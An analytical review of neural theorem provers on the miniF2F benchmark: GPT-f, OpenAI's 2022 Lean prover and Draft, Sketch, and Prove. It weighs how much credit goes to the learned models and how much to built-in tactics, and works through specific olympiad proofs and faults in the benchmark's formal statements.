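Zheng and colleagues state that GPT-f in Lean can solve every miniF2F problem that the tidy baseline solves. The baseline, which uses no learned model, solved 44 test problems. GPT-f solved about 60 at one attempt and about 71 at eight. So about 73% of GPT-f's successes at one attempt, and about 62% at eight, needed no learned model.

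The 73% is strictly an upper limit, because GPT-f may have needed several attempts for some of the 44. But both figures are too low in one respect, because they include only what 17 tactics could prove without hints. Trying squares of differences as hints would have added at least the inequality ab ≤ 1.

In the test half, the tidy baseline solved 22 of the MATH algebra exercises (31.4%) and 18 of those in number theory (30.0%), which together make up 40 of its 44 successes. It solved only about four of the other 114 problems, which include everything from the AMC, the AIME and the IMO. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-f solved about 61 of the MATH exercises and roughly ten of the other problems. The 73% therefore mostly reflects results on textbook exercises, and neither prover solved enough contest problems for a comparable figure there to mean much.

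Within MATH, the model helped more in algebra than in number theory. On the two hardest levels, the baseline solved four exercises in each subject, while GPT-f solved ten in algebra and five in number theory. One possible reason is that a hard algebra exercise can often be solved with `nlinarith` or `field_simp` given the right arguments, whereas a number theory exercise tends to require either a finite calculation or a proof with several steps. The numbers are so small, though, that the difference could be luck.

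The share differs on other collections of theorems. Han and colleagues ran the tidy search, without the four arithmetic tactics, on theorems they had held out from Mathlib. It proved 9.9% of them, about a fifth as many as their best model, which proved 48.4%. They then repeated the test on 2,807 theorems that contributors had added to Mathlib after the training data was collected. The search proved 21.8% of these, 59% as many as the model, which proved 37.1%. Many of the new theorems merely restated definitions, and the tactic `refl` alone closed 11.6% of them. Many of the definitions were also missing from the model's training data. Since the share was a fifth in one test and three-fifths in another with the same prover and library, 73% is not a reliable general figure for provers of that period.

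### Did the tactics cause the gap?

GPT-f's score is almost twenty times as high in Lean as in Metamath. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tactics are the main reason, because they let "the model [...] learn how to guide Lean's automation". Their example is the proof of ab ≤ 1 that uses `nlinarith` with three hints. GPT-f failed to prove the same statement in Metamath, where it would have had to rewrite the goal over a very large number of steps.

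The evidence that tactics matter is much better than the evidence for this explanation's other claim, that the model learned to steer them. At one attempt, GPT-f scored 23.3 percentage points higher in Lean than in Metamath. The tidy baseline, which uses tactics but no model, scored 18.0%, which is 16.7 points higher than GPT-f in Metamath. Because tidy has no training data, the Lean model's training can't explain that score.

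Steering can explain only the remaining problems, which GPT-f proved in Lean and the fixed list of 17 tactics did not. There were about 16 of these in the test set with one attempt per problem, and about 27 with eight. Some of their proofs presumably contain a hint or a witness that the model generated, as in the example. In others, the model may just have used a tactic missing from the list, or used the tactics in an order that the baseline's search did not reach. Zheng and colleagues do not sort the proofs in this way, so the number solved by clever steering could be well below 27.

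There are also reasons to doubt that GPT-f's Metamath result on miniF2F shows how well a language model does without tactics. Polu and Sutskever's model of the same size and type proved 42.6% of theorems held out from Metamath's own library, with four attempts per theorem. A successor with further training and a longer search reached 56.2%. Han and colleagues' model, trained with the recipe behind the Lean version, proved 46.9% of held-out Mathlib theorems. The two libraries differ in difficulty, so these figures do not rank the models, but they are close enough to suggest that the 1.3% on miniF2F reflects trouble with that kind of question rather than general weakness at proving theorems.

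The contents of the training libraries probably contributed to this result. According to Polu and Sutskever, the Metamath library concentrates on well-known, high-level theorems and has few technical lemmas of the kind that students practise on. miniF2F consists largely of such exercises. Metamath still supplied about 3 million proof steps from 38,000 theorems. Mathlib supplied about 128,000 tactic steps written by people, plus more than 20 million auxiliary examples that Han and colleagues extracted from its proofs.

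To make up for this, they generated 400 artificial proofs of sums, divisions and algebraic identities, about 1% of the training data. With these added, the 700-million-parameter model's success rate rose from 12% to 76% on a set of nine-digit additions and from 7% to 82% on simple algebraic identities, but it still proved only 32% of nine-digit divisions. In Lean, `norm_num` and `ring` do all of this routinely. If a problem needs three such calculations and the model gets each one right four times out of five, it will fail about half the time on the calculations alone.

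Han and colleagues found another small difference in the web text used for pretraining. It contained some Lean files, but a search for typical Metamath strings found none, so the model may have started out slightly better prepared for Lean proofs.

Proof length is a more serious complication. A search that expands 128 states cannot produce a proof of more than 128 steps, and Zheng and colleagues say that even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps in Metamath. Polu and Sutskever's generator needed an average of 93 steps for a nine-digit division and 292 for an 18-digit one. The equal step budgets therefore ruled out some Metamath proofs, however good the model was. They also allowed very different amounts of work, since one step in Lean can be a complete run of `nlinarith`, which does its own search, while one step in Metamath is a single substitution.

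The comparison is a fair test of how useful tactics are, because working without them is what makes the proofs long. It is less fair as a test of whether the model or the tactics supplied the mathematical ideas, since much of the work that `norm_num` and `ring` save the model is bookkeeping.

A learned model can also get much better at bookkeeping. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a later system that its developers ran in Lean, in Metamath and in Equations, an environment for proving identities that offers no strong tactics. In Equations the system practised on identities from mathematics books and eventually proved 91.3% of them at least once. A version that did not learn from its own attempts never got above 36%, even after a similar number of tries. One of the successes was

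sinh(x/2) = sinh(x)/√(2(1 + cosh x)),

which took 82 steps, and a formula for tan(3x) took 117. Since the system had trained on these same identities, the result says little about unseen problems. It does show that a model can find long, low-level proofs when it gets enough practice on the right material. GPT-f's Metamath version had 400 artificial proofs and a library full of something else.

So Metamath's 1.3% is probably a low estimate of what a model of that size could have done without tactics. A cleaner experiment would have kept Lean and Mathlib, removed only the strong tactics, and retrained the model to work without them.

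### GPT-3 and ordinary language

Because so much of miniF2F comes from MATH, Zheng and colleagues could also compare their provers with GPT-3, a larger model than GPT-f that answered in ordinary language. GPT-3 had scored 6.0% on the algebra exercises in MATH and 3.9% on number theory. On the exercises that Zheng and colleagues formalised, GPT-f in Lean scored 51.4% in algebra and 41.7% in number theory. The tidy baseline, which used no language model, scored 31.4% and 30.0%.

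Zheng and colleagues treat this as only a rough measure of the benefit of a formal system, because they formalised just a small sample of MATH. They also point out that proof automation alone beats GPT-3 by a wide margin.

The larger difficulty with the comparison is that GPT-3 had to produce the answer, while the provers usually had it in the theorem statement and only had to confirm it. For a question like "what is the remainder when this number is divided by 7?", the formal version is a calculation that `norm_num` can check without any understanding of the question. The provers could also try thousands of steps and have Lean reject the invalid ones, while GPT-3 had no way to check its work. The result is good evidence that Lean's tactics were good at calculation and GPT-3 was poor at it, but it does not show that 17 fixed tactics reasoned better than a language model.

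### Faulty and simplified statements

A prover can also succeed because the formal statement is easier to prove than the contest problem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared every statement in the Lean 4 edition of the benchmark with the original problem. They found errors in about 40% of the formal statements and changed more than 300.

Sixteen statements were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half. One concerns a real number r for which the cube root of r plus its reciprocal equals 3. Mathlib's general power function gives negative numbers a different "cube root" from the one taught at school, so the formal statement has a negative counterexample. In another, the translator left out a pair of brackets.

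Simplified statements were more common, and several of the simplifications do work that a tactic would otherwise leave to the prover. A problem from the 1990 AIME asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The formal version adds three assumptions that the denominators are not zero. `field_simp` needs these before it can clear the fractions. Contestants did not get them, and without them a prover has to establish each one as an intermediate lemma.

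Another exercise is to find the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The old formal statement gives the equations that the points' coordinates a, b, c and d satisfy, which leaves only the algebra of proving that √((a − c)² + (b − d)²) = √10. The repaired version defines the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane, so the prover has to extract the equations itself.

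Ospanov and colleagues published two corrected editions of miniF2F. The milder one, v2s, keeps the answers in the statements and makes the formal statements match the ordinary-language ones. The stricter one, v2c, restores the AMC and IMO problems to their contest form, so a prover may have to choose among five options or find the solutions before proving them correct.

They then tested five language models that write whole Lean proofs, with 32 attempts per problem. On the test half, every model lost between 5 and 10 percentage points on v2s and between 8 and 12 on v2c. The table follows the weakest and the strongest of the five through the repaired v2s statements:

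| Fault in the old statement | Test problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL: solved before → after | Goedel-V2: solved before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 29 → 23 | 37 → 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 21 → 10 | 42 → 36 |
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 8 |

Repairing an unprovable statement can only raise a score, while restoring a simplified one usually lowers it. The restorations had the larger effect here because far more statements had been simplified than were unprovable.

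Ospanov and colleagues remark that the older provers wrote short proofs that relied heavily on solvers such as `nlinarith`. The two older provers in their test lost 11 and 20 of the 45 excessively simplified problems, while the three newer ones, which can write much longer proofs, lost between 6 and 10. The older provers would be expected to lose more if the simplifications had turned contest problems into goals that a tactic could finish. But the newer provers are also better in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

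Ospanov and colleagues did not rerun the provers of 2021, which used an earlier version of Lean. The tidy baseline and GPT-f in Lean had worked from the same statements, so the faults in those statements do not undermine the comparison between them. But removing a step from a problem helps tidy, whose proofs average 1.8 steps, more than almost any other prover. If the statements had been faithful, the share of GPT-f's successes that needed no model would probably have been somewhat lower than 73%.

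The corrected editions may also contain errors. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 editions of five benchmarks. In each of v2s and v2c, they report eight defects with a machine-checked certificate, including three statements with counterexamples. This is hard to reconcile with Ospanov and colleagues' claim to have supplied a verified proof for every problem, unless the two teams used different snapshots of the files. At least five other editions of miniF2F exist, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, researchers often do not report which one they used. Since a change of edition can move a score by ten points, a gap of a few points between two papers may have nothing to do with their provers.

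## OpenAI's one-line olympiad proofs of 2022

The dispute of February 2022 was about a few printed proofs, most of them short enough to check by hand. Working through them shows what the model supplied and how `nlinarith` used it.

### The system and its claim

OpenAI developed its prover from GPT-f, which Zheng and colleagues had tested on miniF2F a few months earlier. Polu and colleagues used a language model with 774 million parameters, which earlier papers had rounded to 700 million. They trained it on web text, then on mathematics and code, and finally on proof steps from Mathlib. The model worked inside a best-first search, which extends the most promising proof state first.

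The model rates each state with one of eleven labels: one for states it predicts it won't prove, one for proofs of more than 20 steps, and nine for shorter proofs. A call to `nlinarith` counts as one step however much computation it does. Polu and colleagues say this rating steers the search toward short proofs, so the one-line style is partly a result of the search's design.

OpenAI's researchers then ran expert iteration on about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, 5,600 inequalities generated by a program, and 327 exercises they had formalised by hand, mostly from contest-preparation textbooks. None of the exercises was in miniF2F. By the end, the prover had solved 100 of the 327.

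OpenAI announced a score of 41.2% on miniF2F, compared with a previous best of 29.3%. Both figures are for eight attempts per problem on the validation half. On the test half, the score rose less than half as much, from 29.2% to 34.5%. Expert iteration accounts for only part of the validation gain. The model it started from already solved 35.5% of the validation problems, helped by new pretraining, a more recent copy of Mathlib, a longer search and the estimate of proof length.

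The solved problems included 26 from the AMC, six from the AIME and two adapted from the IMO. Only the version trained on all three collections solved the two IMO problems.

### IMO 1964, problem 2

The problem says that a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and asks for a proof that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The formal version assumes that a, b and c are positive and that each is less than the sum of the other two. The model's whole proof is one call to `nlinarith` with four hints, which are that the squares of b − a, c − b, a − c and c − a are nonnegative.

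The last two hints are the same fact, since (a − c)² equals (c − a)², and Polu and colleagues note that either can be removed. That leaves the squares of the three differences between sides.

To see why these are enough, call the gap between the two sides G, so that G is 3abc minus the left-hand side. Expanding gives

G = a³ + b³ + c³ + 3abc − a²b − a²c − b²a − b²c − c²a − c²b.

Schur's inequality, a standard tool in olympiad training, says that this expression is never negative when a, b and c are not negative. A contestant who recognises it can cite it and stop, as one of the solutions does in AoPS Wiki's *1964 IMO Problems/Problem 2*, a page on a site for contest mathematics. `nlinarith` has no list of named inequalities to consult, but it can find the following identity:

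2G = (b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)².

In a triangle, the first factor of each product is positive, and the second factor is one of the hints. For sides 3, 4 and 5, the left-hand side of the original inequality is 168 and 3abc is 180, so G is 12. The three products are 6, 16 and 2, which add up to 24, or twice G.

In the certificate, the negated goal, G < 0, has coefficient 2, and the three products above each have coefficient 1. The negated goal, the three triangle conditions and the three different hints alone give 28 products, and the tactic has to find the three used in the certificate.

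Schur's inequality also holds for numbers that are not the sides of a triangle, so a person who cites it barely needs the triangle conditions. The `nlinarith` proof relies on them more, because they happened to supply the three factors it needed. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, which form no triangle, the three products are −1, 4 and 3. Their sum is still positive, but this no longer follows from the signs of the products.

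The identity is also close to another solution on the AoPS Wiki page, which replaces the sides by a = x + y, b = x + z and c = y + z for positive x, y and z. In these letters the gap is

G = z(x − y)² + y(x − z)² + x(y − z)².

The proof contains an ordinary piece of olympiad algebra. The model contributed the three squares, and the tactic worked out which square to multiply by which condition. I would give the tactic most of the credit for this problem, because squares of differences are the first hints anyone would try.

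### AIME 1990, problem 15

Here four real numbers satisfy

ax + by = 3, ax² + by² = 7, ax³ + by³ = 16, ax⁴ + by⁴ = 42,

and contestants have to find ax⁵ + by⁵. The formal version supplies the answer, 20, and asks for a proof.

The usual solution relies on a pattern. If Sₙ stands for axⁿ + byⁿ, then

Sₙ₊₁ = (x + y)Sₙ − xy·Sₙ₋₁.

Putting in the known values gives 16 = 7(x + y) − 3xy and 42 = 16(x + y) − 7xy. Solving these two linear equations gives x + y = −14 and xy = −38. The pattern then gives S₅ = 42·(−14) − 16·(−38) = 20.

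The model's proof rearranges the assumptions slightly and then calls `nlinarith` with the squares of x − y, a + b − 2, x + y − 2 and a − b − 2 as hints. According to Polu and colleagues, the proof needs only the squares of x − y and x + y − 2.

At first sight it is odd that squares should help at all, since the goal is an equation and the usual solution has no inequalities in it. Polu and colleagues do not explain it, but the algebra is short. To follow the usual solution, `nlinarith` would have to multiply the given equations by x + y and by xy. It can multiply only by expressions from its own list of comparisons. That list contains x² and y², which it adds automatically because they occur in the problem, along with the squares in the hints. The two necessary hints supply what is missing:

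2xy = x² + y² − (x − y)²

4(x + y) = x² + y² + 2xy + 4 − (x + y − 2)².

Multiplying an equation by x², y² and (x − y)² and combining the results therefore amounts to multiplying it by xy. The other hint does the same for x + y. The remaining problem is linear, so `linarith` can solve it.

On this route the tactic never uses the fact that squares are not negative. It uses the hints only as something to multiply by. Any nonzero constant would work in place of the 2 in x + y − 2. With 0, the square (x + y)² would yield xy a second time and never x + y alone.

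This hint is better than the ones in the 1964 proof in that few people would think of it. But the model may not have found anything like the reason it works. All four hints are squares of a sum or difference of two variables, three of them with 2 subtracted, and two of the four do nothing. It looks to me as if the model habitually tried squares of this shape and Lean accepted whatever happened to work.

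### IMO 1961, problem 1

The original problem gives three equations,

x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b², xy = z²,

and asks contestants to solve them for x, y and z, then to find the conditions on a and b under which the solutions are distinct positive numbers. The formal version drops the first part and provides the conditions. A prover may assume that x, y and z are distinct, positive and satisfy the equations, and it must show that a > 0, b² < a² and a² < 3b². Polu and colleagues call this a much weaker problem than the original.

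One can see how much weaker by looking for the place where each equation comes in. The condition a > 0 holds because a is a sum of positive numbers. The second follows from a² − b² = 2(xy + yz + zx), which is also positive. For the third,

3b² − a² = (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²,

which is positive because the numbers are distinct. None of this uses the equation xy = z². In the original problem that equation is what makes the system solvable, since it leads to z = (a² − b²)/2a. The formal version turns it into a distraction.

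The model splits the goal into its three parts and calls `nlinarith` on each. It passes hints every time, but Polu and colleagues report that the first two parts do not need them. The third needs the squares of x − y and y − z.

The identity's third square, (z − x)², is not in the hints. It comes from an earlier step in which the model uses `contrapose!`, a tactic that swaps an assumption with the goal and negates both. Instead of proving a² < 3b² from z ≠ x, the proof must now derive z = x from a² ≥ 3b². This helps because the tactic in the final call can use a goal with = but not an assumption with ≠. It refutes z < x and z > x separately, each time multiplying the negated goal by itself to get (z − x)² > 0. Together with the two hints, this makes 3b² − a² positive, which contradicts the assumption.

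Here the model supplied a contraposition as well as a list of squares. Without the contraposition, the hints would have shown only that a² ≤ 3b², and the problem requires a strict inequality. However, `contrapose!` takes no arguments, so a search through a fixed list of tactics could include it. The script also contains many steps that accomplish nothing, such as moving all the assumptions into the goal and straight back out.

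Polu and colleagues attribute such idle steps to their search procedure. The proof about a sum of 98 terms has 13 tactic calls, but betaveros found a version of the same argument with four. In Bailey's thread on the Lean chat server, Will Sawin suggested deleting idle lines before using the proofs as training data. Polu replied that the team was already looking into it.

### A typing error and some easy computations

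OpenAI also wanted to show that its prover could chain several steps of reasoning. Its example was an exercise to find A + B, given that f(x) = Ax + B, g(x) = Bx + A, A ≠ B, and f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = B − A. The left-hand side of the last equation expands to A² − B² + B − A, so A² = B², and since A ≠ B, A + B must be 0.

On the day of the announcement, Bolton Bailey noticed that the formal version had f where it should have had g, so it assumed that f(x) equals both Ax + B and Bx + A for every x. At x = 0 this means A = B, which contradicts the assumption that they differ, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. The model's proof uses this contradiction. It contraposes, supplies 0 as the witness (any number except 1 would also work), and finishes with `simp` and `norm_num`.

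Bailey thought the error was minor because the theorem was still true. Polu answered that it trivialized a problem "supposed to be somewhat challenging", and he added a footnote to the announcement. The exercise came from the training collection, so the error did not affect the miniF2F scores. But it removed one of the two main examples of the model reasoning rather than using `nlinarith`.

In the other example, from the 2020 AMC 12, contestants had to decide what kind of number ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! always is. The answer is a perfect square. The formal statement includes this answer, so the task is to prove that some x has the expression as its square. The model proposed n + 1 for x, and tactics checked it. This term is so short that a program listing expressions by length would reach it almost immediately, though OpenAI presented it as the sort of term that only a neural language model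 can generate.

Polu and colleagues give a miniF2F exercise as an example of a problem that tactics make trivial. The exercise is to find the sum of the last digits of all multiples of 3 between 0 and 50. The model proved that the answer is 78 with the single word `refl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. A student has to find the 16 multiples and add up their last digits, but the Lean proof required no mathematical idea.

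In another exercise, 24x² − 19x − 35 equals a product with unknown coefficients for every x. The model substituted x = 1, 2 and 3 and passed the results to `nlinarith`. Polu and colleagues took this as evidence that the model could evaluate expressions implicitly. Fabian Glöckle objected in Bailey's thread that any three points would have worked. He was right, because a quadratic's values at three points determine its coefficients.

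### The objection on LessWrong

The LessWrong comment that gave the tactics most of the credit appeared under *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a post summarising the announcement. OpenAI had written above the proof of the 1964 problem that the model had invented the arguments to `nlinarith`, and the commenter felt the company was trying too hard to make one line look impressive.

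The commenter thought better of another showcased proof, that

(a² + ab + b²)(b² + bc + c²)(c² + ca + a²) ≥ (ab + bc + ca)³

for all real a, b and c. There the model applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality several times and introduced an intermediate inequality of its own before it called `nlinarith` with the same three squares. Even so, the commenter saw this as a tribute to traditional search methods for algebraic inequalities. A proof of an IMO problem in combinatorics or number theory would have been more convincing.

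One reply distinguished how hard it is to solve the problem, to write the solution in Lean, and to build a learning system that produces the right tactic call. A short proof can still be hard to find. If a call has about ten symbols and each could be any of 10 to 100, there are between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ possible calls, of which perhaps a dozen work. The reply's writer admitted not knowing how traditional solvers would do on such statements, and agreed that the result was no great breakthrough. The first commenter then said that the two basically agreed, and that the criticism had been of OpenAI's tone.

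Others questioned OpenAI's claim that the action space is infinite. One pointed out that a prover can write its tactic calls one character at a time, with at most 256 choices for each, and that the search space for the showcased solutions was then no larger than that of chess or Go. Another objected that a proof may introduce a new statement of any length at any step. Both points are correct, since there are infinitely many possible proofs but only a finite number as short as the printed ones.

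Nine months later, Meta AI (2022) partly answered the challenge about other kinds of problem. It announced that its prover, HyperTree Proof Search, had solved ten IMO problems, five times as many as any earlier system. One of the proofs used arithmetic to reduce a problem to a finite number of cases, which `nlinarith` does not do.

### How many hints would a blind search have to try?

The estimate of 10¹⁰ or more counts every string of symbols as a candidate, but hardly anyone would write a search program that way. A programmer who knew what `nlinarith` does would list only squares. Nobody in the thread counted them, but the calculation is easy.

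There are 27 linear expressions in a, b and c with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, or 26 without the one whose coefficients are all zero. An expression and its negative have the same square, so these give 13 different squares, including the three squares of differences. There are 13 ways to choose one square as a hint, 78 to choose two and 286 to choose three, for a total of 377.

So a loop with no neural network, taking its hints from a list of 13 squares, would find the 1964 proof in at most 377 calls to `nlinarith`. OpenAI's search could make up to 4,096 tactic calls in a single attempt. The list was still a better source of hints for this problem than the model before expert iteration, which never solved it in an evaluation that allowed 64 attempts.

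The AIME problem needs a longer list, because it has four variables and one of the hints it needs contains a constant. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 and constants from −2 to 2, there are 200 different squares and 19,900 pairs. By the algebra above, at least 14 of those pairs would work. A program trying the pairs in random order would need about 1,300 attempts on average, still within the budget of one search. This count favors enumeration more than the first, since it is easier to choose the right family of hints after seeing one that works. The calls to `nlinarith` would also take longer with more variables.

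The argument from the size of the search space therefore fails for these two problems. It is stronger when the missing object isn't a square of something simple. Each additional choice, such as a lemma or a change of variables, multiplies the number of combinations, and the programmer has to know in advance what kind of object to list.

More recent results suggest that traditional solvers without any hints can solve few olympiad inequalities. In *IneqAgent*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several on 20 inequalities from the IMO, its shortlists and national olympiads, with two hours for each problem. Z3, a widely used automatic solver, solved five. The computer algebra system Maple and a sum-of-squares method in the proof assistant Isabelle solved none. An agent that combined a language model with symbolic solvers proved 19.

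He and colleagues also measured what those solvers added. On a larger collection of 186 inequalities, the language model proved 168 by writing Lean proofs and revising them after error messages. Adding the symbolic solvers raised this to 170, and also adding a tree search over lemmas raised it to 175. The greater benefit was that the cost per solved problem fell from 4.7 to 1.4 US cents. But the language model could call Lean's own tactics throughout, and none of the traditional methods tested looped over hints for `nlinarith`. The experiment is therefore good evidence that traditional search does not suffice for such problems in general, but it has little bearing on the 1964 proof.

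### What training added

The best evidence for the model in 2022 comes from comparing it with itself. Polu and colleagues kept Lean, its tactics and the search budget the same and changed only the training. These are the percentages of miniF2F problems solved before and after expert iteration on the full set of problems:

| Half of miniF2F | Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
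| Validation | Before | 28.5 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| Validation | After | 33.6 | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| Test | Before | 25.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| Test | After | 29.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

The tactics were equally strong in both rows, so they cannot explain the difference in results. With one attempt per problem, training added about 12 solved problems on the validation half and nine on the test half. On the validation half, the trained model solved as many problems with eight attempts as the earlier model did with 64.

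Training also took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. One proof search took about six minutes, so the same computing time would have allowed nearly 1,000 more attempts at each of the 488 problems. Polu and colleagues compared training with extra attempts on held-out Mathlib theorems, where training was clearly better. They did not report such a comparison for miniF2F, where the answer is less obvious. But a trained model can be used on other problems without further training, while extra attempts help only with the problem at hand.

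A second experiment used the 5,600 artificial inequalities. The program that generated them starts from well-known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and combines them up to six times. One of the simplest says that

2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a²,

which is the inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y² with other expressions in place of x and y. The hardest combine several such results into sums, products and quotients. Polu and colleagues gave the model proofs of 100 easy examples and none of the hard ones.

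OpenAI then ran two loops, one that retrained the model on its own proofs after each round and one that kept sampling from the original model. At the highest difficulty, the loop with retraining proved six inequalities and the other proved none. Training on easier proofs had let the model find harder ones that sampling alone did not.

Six is a small number, though, out of 800 inequalities at that level. The experiment also compared a trained model with a less trained one, not with a hand-written program. Since another program had built these statements from a short list of theorems and rules, one designed to take them apart again might have done well. But the experiment does show that the model's suggestions mattered. If `nlinarith` and the other tactics had produced the proofs on their own, retraining should have made no difference.

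Polu and colleagues thought their prover's main limitation was that it could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, so it solved hard olympiad problems only occasionally. They also said its intermediate lemmas were often shallow. For example, in a proof that n/(n + 1) tends to 1, the model introduced the lemma that n + 1 is not zero. This lemma let `field_simp` clear a fraction but did not change the structure of the argument.

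## Draft, Sketch, and Prove: a language model plans and Isabelle's automation fills the gaps

OpenAI's 2022 prover produced both the lemmas and the tactic calls, so nobody could test the two skills separately. Later that year, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) split the work between a language model, which outlines a proof as a series of intermediate lemmas, and hand-built automation, which has to prove each one. The researchers could therefore switch off one part at a time and count how many fewer problems the system solved.

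"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" used the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle's users often work in the same way, writing down a list of lemmas and then calling an automated tool on each.

### The three stages

The first stage produces a draft, a proof in ordinary language written by a person or a language model. For the model-written drafts, the researchers mainly used Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. The draft may contain mistakes, since nothing checks it directly.

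In the second stage, Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on computer code, turns the draft into a sketch. This is an Isabelle proof that states its intermediate lemmas but has a placeholder for each justification. Before each problem, the researchers give Codex three example translations from a pool of 20 that they prepared by hand.

In the third stage, automation tries to replace every placeholder with a proof. If any placeholder remains, the attempt fails. The system makes 100 attempts per problem.

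Jiang and colleagues illustrate a sketch with the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, which holds for every real number a. In ordinary notation, its lines are:

| Line of the sketch | What the gap requires |
|---|---|
| (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² | expanding a square |
| 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² | knowing that squares are not negative |
| 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28·(5/28)² | multiplying by 28 |
| 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28·(5/28)·(5/28) | writing out the power |
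| 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28 | arithmetic |
| 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 | noticing that 25/28 < 1 |
| 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 | rearranging |

The researchers cite this sketch as a pattern for the examples in their prompts, so a person probably wrote it. On a new problem, the language model must write everything in the left-hand column and indicate which earlier lines each step uses. The automation does the work in the right-hand column, and the sketch does not specify which tactic to use.

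The only idea in the proof is the square in the first line. In Lean, `nlinarith` could do all seven steps in one call given (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0 as a hint, because 28a² − 10a + 1 equals 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28. Without the hint it fails, for the same reason that it fails on 19x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0. (Multiplying 28a² − 10a + 1 by 9 and writing x for 15a gives kx² − 6x + 9 with k = 1.12, below the limit of 2.) The sketch is much longer than the hint but contains the same idea.

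### Sledgehammer and the eleven tactics

`linarith` uses only facts already in the proof state, while Isabelle's Sledgehammer also searches the library for facts that might help. Sledgehammer is the original hammer, a tool that sends a goal to outside provers and then rebuilds their proof.

Sledgehammer first selects hundreds of possibly relevant facts and translates them, together with the goal, into simpler logics that outside provers such as E, Vampire and Z3 accept. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to reconstruct the argument with Isabelle's own proof methods. Isabelle checks the reconstruction, so the outside provers don't have to be trusted, just as `linarith`'s oracle doesn't. In the tool's manual, Blanchette calls its results "correct by construction".

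Suppose the goal is to show that a number divisible by 4 is also divisible by 2. Sledgehammer returns a one-line proof that names two library facts, that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even. The user does not need to know the name of either fact.

Sledgehammer sometimes fails on goals that a simple tactic would close. Jiang and colleagues therefore try eleven tactics first, for up to ten seconds each, and call Sledgehammer only if all of them fail:

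- `auto`, `simp`, `blast`, `fastforce` and `force` simplify the goal or search for a short logical argument.
- `eval` computes the answer.
- `presburger`, `arith` and `linarith` handle linear arithmetic.
- `sos` looks for sums of squares.
- `auto` with a set of rules called `field_simps` rearranges fractions and other algebraic expressions.

Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F. Adding the eleven tactics doubled this to 20.9%, a little above the 18.0% that the tidy baseline reached in Lean. Contest problems tend to need calculation more than obscure library facts, which would explain why such simple tactics helped so much. One of them, `sos`, could probably prove 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 without any sketch.

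### Two proofs that the system found

The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. Minerva drafted the solution and Codex wrote these five lines. The right-hand column shows how the automation closed each gap:

| Line written by Codex | Closed by |
|---|---|
| 21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + 7n + 1 | `auto` |
| 14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1 | `auto` |
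| gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1 | `auto` |
| gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1 | Sledgehammer, using Z3 |
| the theorem itself | `blast` |

The first two lines are Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (gcd) and contain the idea of the proof. Sledgehammer connected them with the gcd in the fourth line, using about ten library facts that appeared in neither language model's output. Jiang and colleagues think it highly unlikely that either the language model or the automation could have finished this proof alone.

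A human draft of the same proof failed. Its author had written (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b, as mathematicians often do. Codex copied the notation into Isabelle, where it means an ordered pair, and the resulting lemma was false.

Another success relied mostly on Isabelle's library. The problem was to prove that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ whenever x > −1. Minerva drafted an induction full of faulty algebra, and Codex set up an induction starting from n = 0. The automation then proved the main step by citing the library theorem `Bernoulli_inequality`, which is the statement to be proved, so the finished script contains an induction it doesn't need.

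Jiang and colleagues checked 50 of the Minerva drafts that had led to formal proofs. Of these, 29 were correct, 16 contained a clear error and five merely restated the conclusion. For 13 of the 21 bad drafts, the system made little use of the draft and the automation found a proof by itself. In the other eight, Codex left out the mistake or corrected it. The automation could have solved 23 of the 50 problems without a draft or a sketch.

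### Switching the parts off

These are the main results on the 244 test problems:

| Condition | Solved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and eleven tactics | 20.9% |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Full method, drafts by the largest Minerva model | 38.9% |
| Human drafts, no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| No drafts | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, no automated provers | 30.3% |

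The sketches raised the number of solved problems from 51 to 96. Part of that increase could come from repetition, because the full method runs the automation on every gap in up to 100 sketches, while the baseline runs it once on the original goal. But repeating a failed search on the same goal would be very unlikely to solve 45 more problems.

The draft matters less than the sketch. The system still solved 34.0% of problems when Codex wrote the sketch directly from the formal statement, without a draft. The quality of the draft also made little difference. The system solved 35.3% with drafts from the smallest version of Minerva, which has 8 billion parameters, and 38.9% with drafts from the 540-billion-parameter version. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck had moved from drafting to sketching and proving.

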